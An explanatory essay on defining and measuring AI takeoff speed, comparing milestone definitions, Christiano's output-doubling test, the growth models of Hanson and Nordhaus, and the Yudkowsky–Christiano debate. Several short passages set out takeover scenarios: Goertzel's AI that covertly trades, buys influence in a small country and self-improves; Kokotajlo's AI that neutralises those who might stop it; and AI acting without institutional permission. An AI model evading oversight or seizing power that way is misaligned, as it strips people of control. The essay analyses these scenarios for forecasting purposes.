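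Each milestone has a more exact test, which imagines putting the AI into the present day. An automated coder passes if a project could replace all its human coders with it, using at most 5% of the project's computing power, and still go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also have excellent "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. To pass its test, it must use 1% of the computing power to match a project in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one.

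To count as expert-dominating, an AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. This is a compromise between Davidson's "perform" and "automate", because it requires many copies of the AI but not enough to replace everyone.

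The doubled gaps are harder to test. The AI Futures Project measures them in standard deviations, a unit for how far someone is from a group's average. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be nine above it. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good, so there is no actual group of people to compare the AI with. The project therefore imagines drawing researchers from parallel Earths. This makes the definition precise, but nobody could check directly that an AI had met it.

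The AI Futures Project has also changed its milestones. Its previous model, from April 2025, started from a "superhuman coder", which had to be as productive as a project whose coders were all as good as its best one, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. An automated coder is less demanding and should arrive no later, so a takeoff measured from it should be at least as long. The project kept the name "superhuman AI researcher" but dropped a similar requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. Two forecasts of the time from "superhuman AI researcher" to superintelligence could therefore differ only because one uses the older definition. When the project compared its two models, it avoided this problem by measuring both from the superhuman coder.

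*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* gives another interval, which starts with AI that can triple the amount of research labour and ends with AI that makes top human scientists obsolete. That endpoint is close to the start of the AI Futures Project's final stage, which runs from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence.

### One trajectory, several lengths

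An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at year 0. It reaches human level at year 3.5, with enough copies to automate all cognitive tasks. A superhuman AI researcher follows at year 4, and superintelligence, in the ordinary sense, at year 5.

| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of tasks | Year 0 | Year 3.5 | 3.5 years |
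| Bostrom, ending at ordinary superintelligence | Year 3.5 | Year 5 | 1.5 years |
| AI Futures Project, from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

Someone who says takeoff took 3.5 years and someone who says 1.5 agree about every event in this history. Davidson's interval and Bostrom's don't overlap. The AI Futures Project's figure also depends on which milestone comes first. If an automated coder had arrived at year 2.5, the time from then to superintelligence would be 2.5 years instead of one.

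All of these lengths fall within Bostrom's moderate band only because of the numbers in the example. If AI took 25 years to get from 20% to 100% of tasks and then became superintelligent in three days, Davidson's interval would be slow by Bostrom's thresholds and Bostrom's own would be fast.

Now suppose the takeoff ends only when a single AI outperforms all of humanity together, and this happens at year 15. The extra ten years are plausible because a system can be better than any individual at nearly everything without matching the combined work of eight billion people, who specialise, run experiments in parallel and check one another's results. Matching that work might require far more chips and power stations.

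Measured from human level, the takeoff now lasts 11.5 years, and it is not clear which of Bostrom's labels applies. One could call it moderate because it lasts years rather than decades, but people would have much longer to respond than "moderate" suggests. The description of events up to year 5 hasn't changed.

This higher end point is closer to Bostrom's own than the one in the table. His strong superintelligence is vastly beyond humanity combined, so even year 15 would be too early. If AI reached that level at year 25, the takeoff would last 21.5 years by his definition, which makes it slow. Someone who remembered only the word "superintelligence", and not the full definition, would call the same history moderate.

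### Why published figures are hard to compare

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, repeats Bostrom's three bands but adds that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are "generally ambiguous". One ambiguity is whether to judge a single AI system or all its copies together. A hundred million copies working together might be as capable as humanity even if no single copy is. In the invented trajectory, judging the copies together might end the takeoff at year 6 instead of year 15. Bostrom's stage of matching civilization refers to a single system, but it is not obvious what counts as one, since a hundred million copies that share a memory and a goal could be one system or many.

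Uneven abilities make both the start and the end of the interval hard to set. An AI that matches people at their best skills may be far ahead of them at arithmetic, recall and speed. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argued that if an AI's quality of thought improved to human level, the AI would immediately be superintelligent because of its other advantages. On that view, Bostrom's interval could be close to zero even if AI had improved gradually for decades, because nearly all of the improvement would have happened before the interval began.

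The length of a takeoff can even be negative. Suppose human level means matching people at every cognitive task, and superintelligence means being far better than the best humans at nearly every task. If an AI is far better than every expert at 97% of tasks by year 4 but can't reliably do the other 3% until year 6, it becomes superintelligent two years before it reaches human level. The mistake is to use "every" in one definition and "nearly every" in the other, which is easy to do when the definitions come from different authors.

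Davidson's percentages avoid this problem, because AI has to pass 20% before it can reach 100%. But they make the takeoff's length sensitive to the last few tasks. If AI could automate 99% of cognitive work after three years and needed another nine for the rest, the takeoff would last twelve years, even though the world would have changed enormously by year three. A stated cut-off such as 99% would be safer than either 100% or the "~100%" that Davidson sometimes writes.

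Comparisons also go wrong when one person measures what AI could do and another measures what it does. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI forecasts of technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They think much of the apparent disagreement, though not all of it, comes from confusing the three. They add that people with similar training often still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

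An example from Sarma and colleagues shows how hard it is to keep forecast targets apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the AI Futures Project describes it as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which requires only capability. If that wording is right, the 69-year gap comes from asking about tasks in one question and occupations in the other, not from the time needed for adoption. These dates are timelines rather than takeoff lengths, but takeoff forecasts depend on the same kind of thresholds.

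Deployment can make a takeoff look longer or shorter. In the invented trajectory, AI could automate 20% of tasks in year 0 and all of them by year 3.5. If licensing rules and cautious customers slowed companies down, so that they automated 20% of tasks in year 2 and the rest by year 20, the change in working life would take 18 years. If companies instead waited until AI could do whole jobs, they might reach 20% in year 3 and finish in year 5, so the change would take two years, compared with 3.5 for the technical progress behind it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a case like this, in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until just before it becomes transformative.

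### What a stated speed has to include

A claim about takeoff speed needs at least a quantity, a starting value, an end value and the time between them. For AI capability, the definition of the quantity has to specify which tasks count, how to weight them, and whether it applies to one system or to all copies. Each threshold should specify how many of the tasks AI must master, how well, and with how much money or computing power. If the standard is human performance, it has to specify which humans. The claim must also make clear whether AI could do the work or is already doing it, and whether time is measured by an ordinary clock.

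A label such as "moderate" is optional, and anyone who uses one should say where it begins and ends. Davidson gives the length in years instead, partly because a takeoff that people call slow can still be fast, as Astral Codex Ten notes. For the invented trajectory, a complete statement would be that AI took 3.5 calendar years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. Describing what happened after that would require a second statement with its own thresholds.

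## Measuring takeoff by economic growth

World output is the total value of goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for price changes. Measuring takeoff by output growth avoids having to decide when AI reached human level or what counts as superintelligence. But output depends on how widely AI is adopted as well as on what it can do.

### Christiano's output test

Christiano proposed the best-known economic definition in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". As AI Impacts quotes him, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. He added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling arrives without a four-year doubling before it.

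Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, in four years at about 19%, and in one year at 100%. So in a slow takeoff, the world economy spends several years growing at around six times the 3% rate before it reaches more than thirty times that rate.

The wording leaves open whether the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins, or only before it ends. AI Impacts adopts the first reading. Under the second, almost any takeoff would count as slow. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for decades and then doubles during 2040. By the start of December 2040, output would be more than twice its level four years earlier, so even this very abrupt change would count as slow.

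Two invented histories show how the test works on the stricter reading. Output in year 0 is 100.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual history | 100 | 110 | 125 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Sudden history | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 130 | 260 |

In the gradual history, output doubles between year 0 and year 4, and the first one-year doubling comes between years 5 and 6. This passes the test, so Christiano would call this takeoff slow. The sudden history has a one-year doubling at the same time, but output rises by only 26%, from 103 to 130, in the four years before it, so this takeoff is fast.

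The gradual history fails the eight-year version, though. Its first two-year doubling runs from 150 in year 3 to 300 in year 5. If output had been growing by 3% a year before year 0, it would have risen by only about 74% in the eight years up to year 3. The two versions agree if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (eight years, four, two, one), but they can disagree when growth accelerates less evenly. Anyone who uses the test should say which version they mean.

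### How fast "slow" is

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is very fast by historical standards. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the next about 600. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, and doublings since then have taken 20 years or more. A four-year doubling would be nearly four times as fast as the fastest so far. If the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence also took about four years, Bostrom would classify it as moderate.

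AI output could also grow very quickly during a slow takeoff. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works out how quickly, assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose people produce 100 units every year, while AI output starts at about 1 unit and triples every year. Total output is then 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400 in successive years. The first one-year doubling is from 200 to 400, and output almost doubled in the four years before it. A little ordinary growth in human production would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

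If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI was producing 50 units and people 100. Total output would have risen by only half over the previous four years, from about 100 units, so the takeoff would be fast. In this simple model, the dividing line is therefore AI output roughly tripling every year.

Christiano chose the test because he thought the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence. He expected very powerful AI, enough for perhaps 50% growth a year but not 100%, to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably years before. In that case superintelligence would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. This is why he described slow takeoff as AI having a larger impact sooner.

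Yudkowsky objected to that description in his comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's impact to come early relative to superintelligence but late relative to the present. He is right that "sooner" needs a reference point. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 and a four-year doubling in the early 2050s believes in a slow takeoff, but expects large economic effects much later than someone who predicts a sudden takeoff in 2030.

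### Hanson's growth modes

AI Impacts checked whether world output has ever sped up abruptly enough to fail the test. Output has never doubled in even four years, so they kept only the test's four-to-one ratio and looked for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. They found two apparent cases, neither of them the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It probably also sped up abruptly enough between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such early periods are sparse.

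Hanson's account of economic history offers an explanation for the difference. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modeled estimates of world product over two million years as a few periods of roughly steady exponential growth, or modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode increased world product a few hundred times over, and each grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. The transition to farming was sharp because farming largely substituted for hunting, while the transition to industry was smoother because industry complemented farming and the two grew side by side.

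Hanson suggested that another growth mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in weeks or days rather than years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he put the current doubling time at about fifteen years, roughly a sixtieth of what it was under farming. If growth in a new mode were a hundred times faster again, output would double about every eight weeks.

This argument does not depend on AI. It is an extrapolation from very few transitions, and Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. His fuller conclusion, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, holds only if a new transition resembles the old ones. He also thought the shift from farming to industry was still unfinished and that the doubling time was slowly falling towards six years, but the doublings listed in *Hyperbolic growth* have become slower since 1975.

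The contrast between substitution and complementarity is more useful for understanding takeoff. The change may be as sharp as the shift to farming if AI can replace what people and existing industries do, or as smooth as industrialisation if AI mainly makes them more productive and still depends on them.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus built a growth model around this question of substitution and defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. At that rate output doubles in 3.8 years, which is close to Christiano's four-year doubling.

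The model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. Output grows at the rate

α × (growth in the quantity of capital + growth in its productivity) + (1 − α) × growth in labour,

where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, α equals capital's share of national income. What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace labour with capital.

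If the elasticity is below one, α shrinks towards zero as computers improve, and the economy eventually grows no faster than its workforce. If it is one, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above one, α rises towards one. Capital then produces nearly everything, including more capital, and each new unit is better than the last. Growth accelerates without limit even though, as *Failed Singularity Model* notes, the rate of innovation never changes.

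In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the workforce stays the same size. Growth accelerates modestly for decades, but after about 70 years it goes "off the charts". By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year even though capital takes almost all the income, because workers receive a tiny share of an enormous total.

Nordhaus then tested whether the American economy was on this path, mostly with data up to about 2014.

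| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between labour and capital is above one | It is close to one, and the data cannot reliably distinguish it from one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by close to half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
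| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The overall ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | It did, though from a low base | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity surges in other industries that use information technology, even if official figures miss its improvement | There was no broad surge | Negative |

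He also looked for a weaker effect on the demand side. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, those goods would dominate the economy and pull growth up. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending shifted away from such goods slightly more often than toward them, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His 2021 version addressed the same question, and *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his answer there as not before 2100. Both versions came out before AI chatbots were widely used.

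The dates are the weakest part of the work. Nordhaus got them by extending past trends until capital's share of income, or information capital's share of the capital stock, reached 80%, and he called such projections primitive. Extending a slow trend is especially unreliable when the hypothesis is that the trend will accelerate. The negative results are stronger, because they show that decades of rapid progress in computing had not sped up the rest of the economy.

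Still, they cannot rule out a later change. Nordhaus pointed out that going from two pilots in a plane to one doubles labour productivity, while going from one to none makes it infinite. His data come from a period in which computers mostly reduced the number of workers a task needed, rather than replacing all of them. An elasticity estimated from that period may be a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do the whole task without workers.

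### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth is the wrong thing to measure. He thinks people worried about AI need to know when the "point of no return" will come, which is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI progress, but they may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow after AI gains those abilities.

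A single AI system could steer a political faction from behind the scenes even if it cost a million dollars a day. But to speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers in many jobs, and businesses need time to design products and build factories. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI to themselves, so technology that could raise output would never be for sale.

Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for other societies to reverse this. But world output was still roughly on its old trend and did not take off until around 1850. In the discussion of the essay's forum copy, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic argued that growth was already high by historical standards at that point. A reply translated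 the example to modern speeds. American output would double in 15 years and then in seven, and an observer would start to suspect a new kind of growth only at the end of the seven years. The point of no return would have passed by then, on Kokotajlo's reading of history.

He proposed judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. By his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that there are small AI failures to learn from, concern about the risks is widespread, many different AI systems and competing projects exist, and AI has already made the world strange. He then described two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's lead to opposite conclusions.

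In one scenario, people have years of warning from profitable and visibly improving AI, but the products spread so slowly that output growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking, which is too expensive to change the economy much, but it neutralises the people who might stop it. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test even though the decisive part was sudden.

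The strongest argument for measuring takeoff by output is that output adds up every use of AI, weighted by what people will pay for it. Announcing superintelligence would not by itself double the world's supply of meals, houses and medical treatment. Output is also a reasonable proxy for power. Christiano regarded it as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages, and AI that can outmanoeuvre governments could presumably also do a great deal of paid work. Kokotajlo's definition has nothing comparable to a growth rate and doesn't mention duration, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether his conditions were met.

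Kokotajlo considered the related objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He replied that speeding up growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might well be able to do what one of the disasters requires. He accepted, though, that growth could speed up years before the point of no return. His argument is a good reason not to use growth as a warning sign, but a weaker reason not to use it to measure how fast the economy changes. He agreed that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than output for what he cares about.

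### Rapid progress inside a laboratory

Christiano's test works worst when AI improves quickly but hardly anyone uses it. Suppose that between January 2031 and June 2032, a laboratory's AI goes from human level to superintelligence. The laboratory uses nearly all its computers for research and sells $500 billion worth of services a year, which is 0.5% of a $100 trillion world economy. Growth stays near 3%, so someone looking only at output would see nothing unusual.

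The AI took eighteen months to become superintelligent, but whether the test classifies the takeoff as slow or fast depends on how the laboratory releases the technology. If it releases the technology gradually from 2036, and output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in successive years, output more than doubles in four years. If output then doubles again in 2040 alone, the takeoff is slow. If the laboratory instead releases everything at once and output doubles within a year, the takeoff is fast. If it never releases anything, neither doubling occurs and the test gives no result.

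Yudkowsky's own forecast creates a different problem, because he expected growth to stay roughly on trend until a superintelligent AI kills everyone, after which there may be no world output in the ordinary sense. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system over a few days as a one-year doubling, which would make the takeoff fast. But this requires counting whatever the AI makes as output, even though nobody would be left to buy it or calculate its price.

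Christiano's test should therefore be read as a measure of how suddenly AI changes the economy, so it belongs on the scale of social impact rather than AI strength.

### The diffusion argument

The laboratory example assumes that a superintelligence would have large economic effects whenever its owners released it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this kind of assumption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that a technology changes society only as people and institutions learn to use it, so the pace of change depends on adoption even when the underlying methods improve quickly. On this view, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt without large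 disruptions.

An early reader of Nordhaus's paper made a similar argument, that businesses took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity, and that computers capable of enormous calculations have made almost no inroads into carpentry. Nordhaus accepted this about earlier inventions, which multiplied human work, but he replied that a superintelligence would also take over the job of automating other jobs. People have so far kept inventing new tasks while machines took over old ones, but machines that do the automating might outpace them. He called this highly speculative.

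Falling costs are another reason to expect faster diffusion, according to Genewein and colleagues. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford today's most expensive AI work, even if the best AI stopped improving, and they think this would bring industrial-scale automation. They acknowledge that any tasks still requiring people would become bottlenecks.

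Christiano expected the delay to shrink as AI improves. He argued that today's AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and the AI in between will take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky thought this overlooked why the delay exists, which is mostly regulation and the reluctance of companies and governments to change. He said that countries could already raise output a great deal by opening their borders and building more houses, but that this is illegal, and that AI that builds houses will be illegal too. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* applies the same point to the GDP growth test. If governments keep AI out of housing and medicine, very strong AI tools could exist but make few people rich.

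Yudkowsky largely agrees with the diffusion argument that institutions will be slow to adopt AI. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions will keep controlling how society uses it, because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to act without their permission. Data on how quickly hospitals and banks adopt today's AI cannot settle this disagreement, since both sides expect slow adoption. The data do matter to his disagreement with Christiano, whose slow takeoff requires weaker AI to overcome these institutional barriers first.

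The arguments about diffusion also combine two kinds of obstacle that affect growth differently. One is a delay, such as the time a regulator takes to approve a medical system. If every AI product reached the market five years late, the growth curve would shift five years later without changing shape, and Christiano's test would give the same result. Unequal delays change the result. If early products take ten years to spread and later, better ones take one, their effects arrive together and output can jump.

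The other kind of obstacle is a shortage of something AI can't replace. Nordhaus observed that people may love their iPhones but "cannot eat the electronic output". If production needs land, energy or human care in nearly fixed proportions, better AI eventually stops adding much to output. Output might never double in a year, and then it would be impossible to classify the takeoff as slow or fast.

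### What growth detects and how late

Growth figures can show that AI is changing production on a large scale, but they are much worse at showing how much better the AI has become. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can supply, such as software and advice, and half on housing, and always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, a $100 basket now costs $55, so the same income buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes its half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same income buys about twice as much, so the further thousandfold improvement in the technology adds only about a tenth to measured output.

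Christiano's test can confirm a slow takeoff only after output has doubled over four years, and a fast one only after output has doubled within a single year. Unusual growth would appear earlier. The fastest doubling on record took 15 years, which required growth of less than 5% a year, so the 10% growth in year 1 of the gradual history would already stand out, five years before output had doubled in a single year. One such year might be a recovery from a war or a deep recession, but two or three would be hard to explain that way.

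AI's own output would give an earlier signal than total output. In the example where AI output triples every year, it adds only about 2% to total output in the first year and 7% in the second, and two years later total output begins its first one-year doubling. Someone tracking AI output separately would have seen the tripling from the beginning, although they couldn't have known how long it would last. This is one reason to follow AI revenue and adoption before they show up in world output.

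Growth figures give the least warning when takeoff is fastest. In the sudden history, growth stays below 4% a year until year 5, when it reaches 15%. Statisticians would publish that figure during year 6, while output was doubling.

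## Telling a smooth takeoff from a sharp one

The gradual and sudden histories of world output reached their first one-year doubling at the same time, but their curves had different shapes. A takeoff is smooth if progress continues along its earlier curve, even if that curve was already getting steeper, and sharp if progress jumps away from it.

### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so AI research speeds up early, whereas in a sharp one, nobody makes serious use of AI in AI research until near the end. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold complains that people call a smooth takeoff "slow" when it might well bring superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one. He had long assumed that a "slow takeoff" was one that took more time.

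Suppose researchers without AI would need 20 years to build superintelligence. If AI doubles the speed of their research after four years, and doubles it again after another four, they finish in ten years. Now suppose they get no help from AI for 15 years, and then a breakthrough gives them an AI that does the remaining five years of work in a week. This takeoff is sharper, but superintelligence arrives five years later than in the smooth case.

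The example depends on when the breakthrough comes. If it came in year 3, the sharp path would easily finish first, and Arnold only weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster. The smooth path's advantage is also a matter of timelines, since it finishes at an earlier date but the sharp takeoff is still shorter once it begins. Arnold is still right to worry that a minister who hears experts predict a slow takeoff may conclude that there is plenty of time, when the experts only meant that they expect no sudden jump.

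Arnold would also accept "soft" and "hard", but those words already mix duration with other things. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* also includes location, describing a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. A takeoff could be abrupt without being local, for example if somebody published a breakthrough and fifty companies used it the same week.

### Four combinations

These invented histories all start at human-level AI and end at superintelligence.

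| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Ever larger training runs get there in 18 months, at the pace that earlier runs had set. | AI improves a little every year, as it did before, and gets there in 40 years. |
| Sharp | A laboratory has a crucial insight on Monday and a superintelligence by Friday. | One insight takes AI halfway in a week. The other half takes 40 years, because it requires new kinds of chips. |

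By Bostrom's durations, the Monday-to-Friday takeoff is hard, the 18-month one is moderate, and both 40-year ones are slow, even though one of them has no surprises and the other starts with an enormous one.

People tend to find the smooth and short case the least intuitive. A commenter on Arnold's post explained how it could happen. Suppose more computing power is all it takes, and the first AI to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train while superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. If the largest training runs grow by that factor every year, the two arrive a year apart, with no break in the trend.

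The sharp and long case has a precedent in architecture. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen. Egyptian builders then raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Such stalls may not be typical, though. Grace found that 15 of 38 technological trends had changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She tentatively concluded that a jump makes further fast progress more likely.

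AGI researcher Ben Goertzel introduced the term "semi-hard takeoff" in *Semihard Takeoff* (2014). In a semi-hard takeoff, an AI takes a few years to go from slightly below human level to massively superhuman, with people and institutions involved throughout. Goertzel thought a five-minute takeoff unlikely, partly because someone would notice the AI ordering hardware or using the network in strange ways. A commenter replied that researchers go home at night and leave their systems running. In Goertzel's scenario, an AI makes a fortune in the financial markets, buys influence in a small country, and improves itself there while paying people to work for it.

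Semi-hard takeoff is mostly a claim about duration, and on Bostrom's scale it would be moderate. It doesn't specify whether progress is smooth or sharp. Goertzel's AI could improve steadily in its adopted country, or make one great leap in its second year there.

### One project or many firms

The argument over shape goes back to a 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, later published as a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can take over the world. Hanson doubted that a sensible investor would fund it, because bursts of mutual improvement happen often in the history of technology and usually run out quickly. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse and other tools to make its own staff more productive. The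 tools spread widely, but they did not enable the laboratory to take over the world.

Hanson therefore expected progress to come from many tools and many firms, which trade with one another and copy one another's advances. People would keep up because they can use AI, learn from it, study how it works and share what they find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik also predicts a soft takeoff, in which many sectors of society adjust together to incremental advances, although he doesn't rule out a single project racing ahead.

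Yudkowsky thought AI would break this pattern because an AI that redesigns itself also improves the designer, while Engelbart's better tools left their users' brains unchanged. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he also argued that once a project has a program that works about as well as a brain, it can make the program 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. The project would then have more brainpower than went into designing the program, and nobody outside would have had time to copy it.

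Both arguments depend on how much of a developer's progress leaks to others. Hanson's firms stay level because they buy, imitate and hire from one another. A laboratory that kept its best system secret would cut most of those links, as UberTool would, but it would have a much better tool.

### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano part

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) sides with Hanson but gives a simpler argument. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. Christiano therefore expected weaker AI to transform the world before superintelligence arrives.

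In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version comes first, but denies that its effect will be only slightly smaller. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact on their environment. He adds that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

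Yudkowsky's old comparison with a nuclear chain reaction shows how this could happen. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. At 1.001 new neutrons, it grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds, even though the two piles of uranium are almost identical. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI has a similar threshold, and that the AI just below it might come five days before the AI just above it, rather than five years.

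Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could appear all at once. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems and will make whatever gains in usefulness they can along the way. Yudkowsky answered that the example is still relevant, because if evolution could get from chimpanzees to people with few genetic changes, then designs exist in which a small change brings a huge range of new abilities. AI developers might find one too, he argued.

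Christiano's picture also ends in an explosion. He expects AI to improve gradually until people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so the doublings never add up to more than a year. This takeoff is hardly slow, but it is smooth, because the AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not after a leap.

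Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that there will be precursors and that progress will eventually be very fast. They disagree about how much the last precursors will be worth. Christiano thinks AI just short of the threshold will already be enormously useful, so companies will have invested trillions of dollars in it and nobody will find a cheap, large improvement that everyone else missed. Yudkowsky expects regulation and institutional caution to keep companies from making most of the money such AI could earn. He thinks AGI will first exist as a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale.

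Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what to conclude from the Go program AlphaGo. Yudkowsky points out that it contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano thinks such breaks happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and can't happen once a field is spending as much as it usefully can. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then started using it. That would be Arnold's sharp case, because many unused improvements would take effect at once. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano puts the chance of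 a fast takeoff at about a third.

The disagreement is difficult to test in advance. Christiano proposed that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and that Yudkowsky should expect it to jump from much worse than people to much better. Yudkowsky replied that his confident predictions concern a later stage. Years of smooth progress would therefore support Christiano's account of those years but provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's threshold. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out that extending a straight line shows how high it will be in 2027, but not which height matters. That is fair, but believers in a threshold should then say what would count against it.

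### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, made a different case for a sharp takeoff in 2025. He believes that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that another kind of AI will, using a learning method similar to the human cortex's. His evidence that such a method exists is the cortex itself, which he regards as roughly one algorithm repeated across its whole surface. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and humans went from the savannah to the moon without any change to it.

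Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. Byrnes's new kind of AI would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would look like a toy for most of that time, because language models could already do everything it could. By the time it did anything impressive, most of the work would be over. Byrnes guesses that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that assumes language models drive progress. He expects this to take between zero and two calendar years. At the lower end, a single training run would pass both points in the same week.

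Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on AI that is good at AI research, but Byrnes's does not. He thinks an AI able to do such research would already be good at nearly everything else, so recursive self-improvement would only shorten an already short takeoff.

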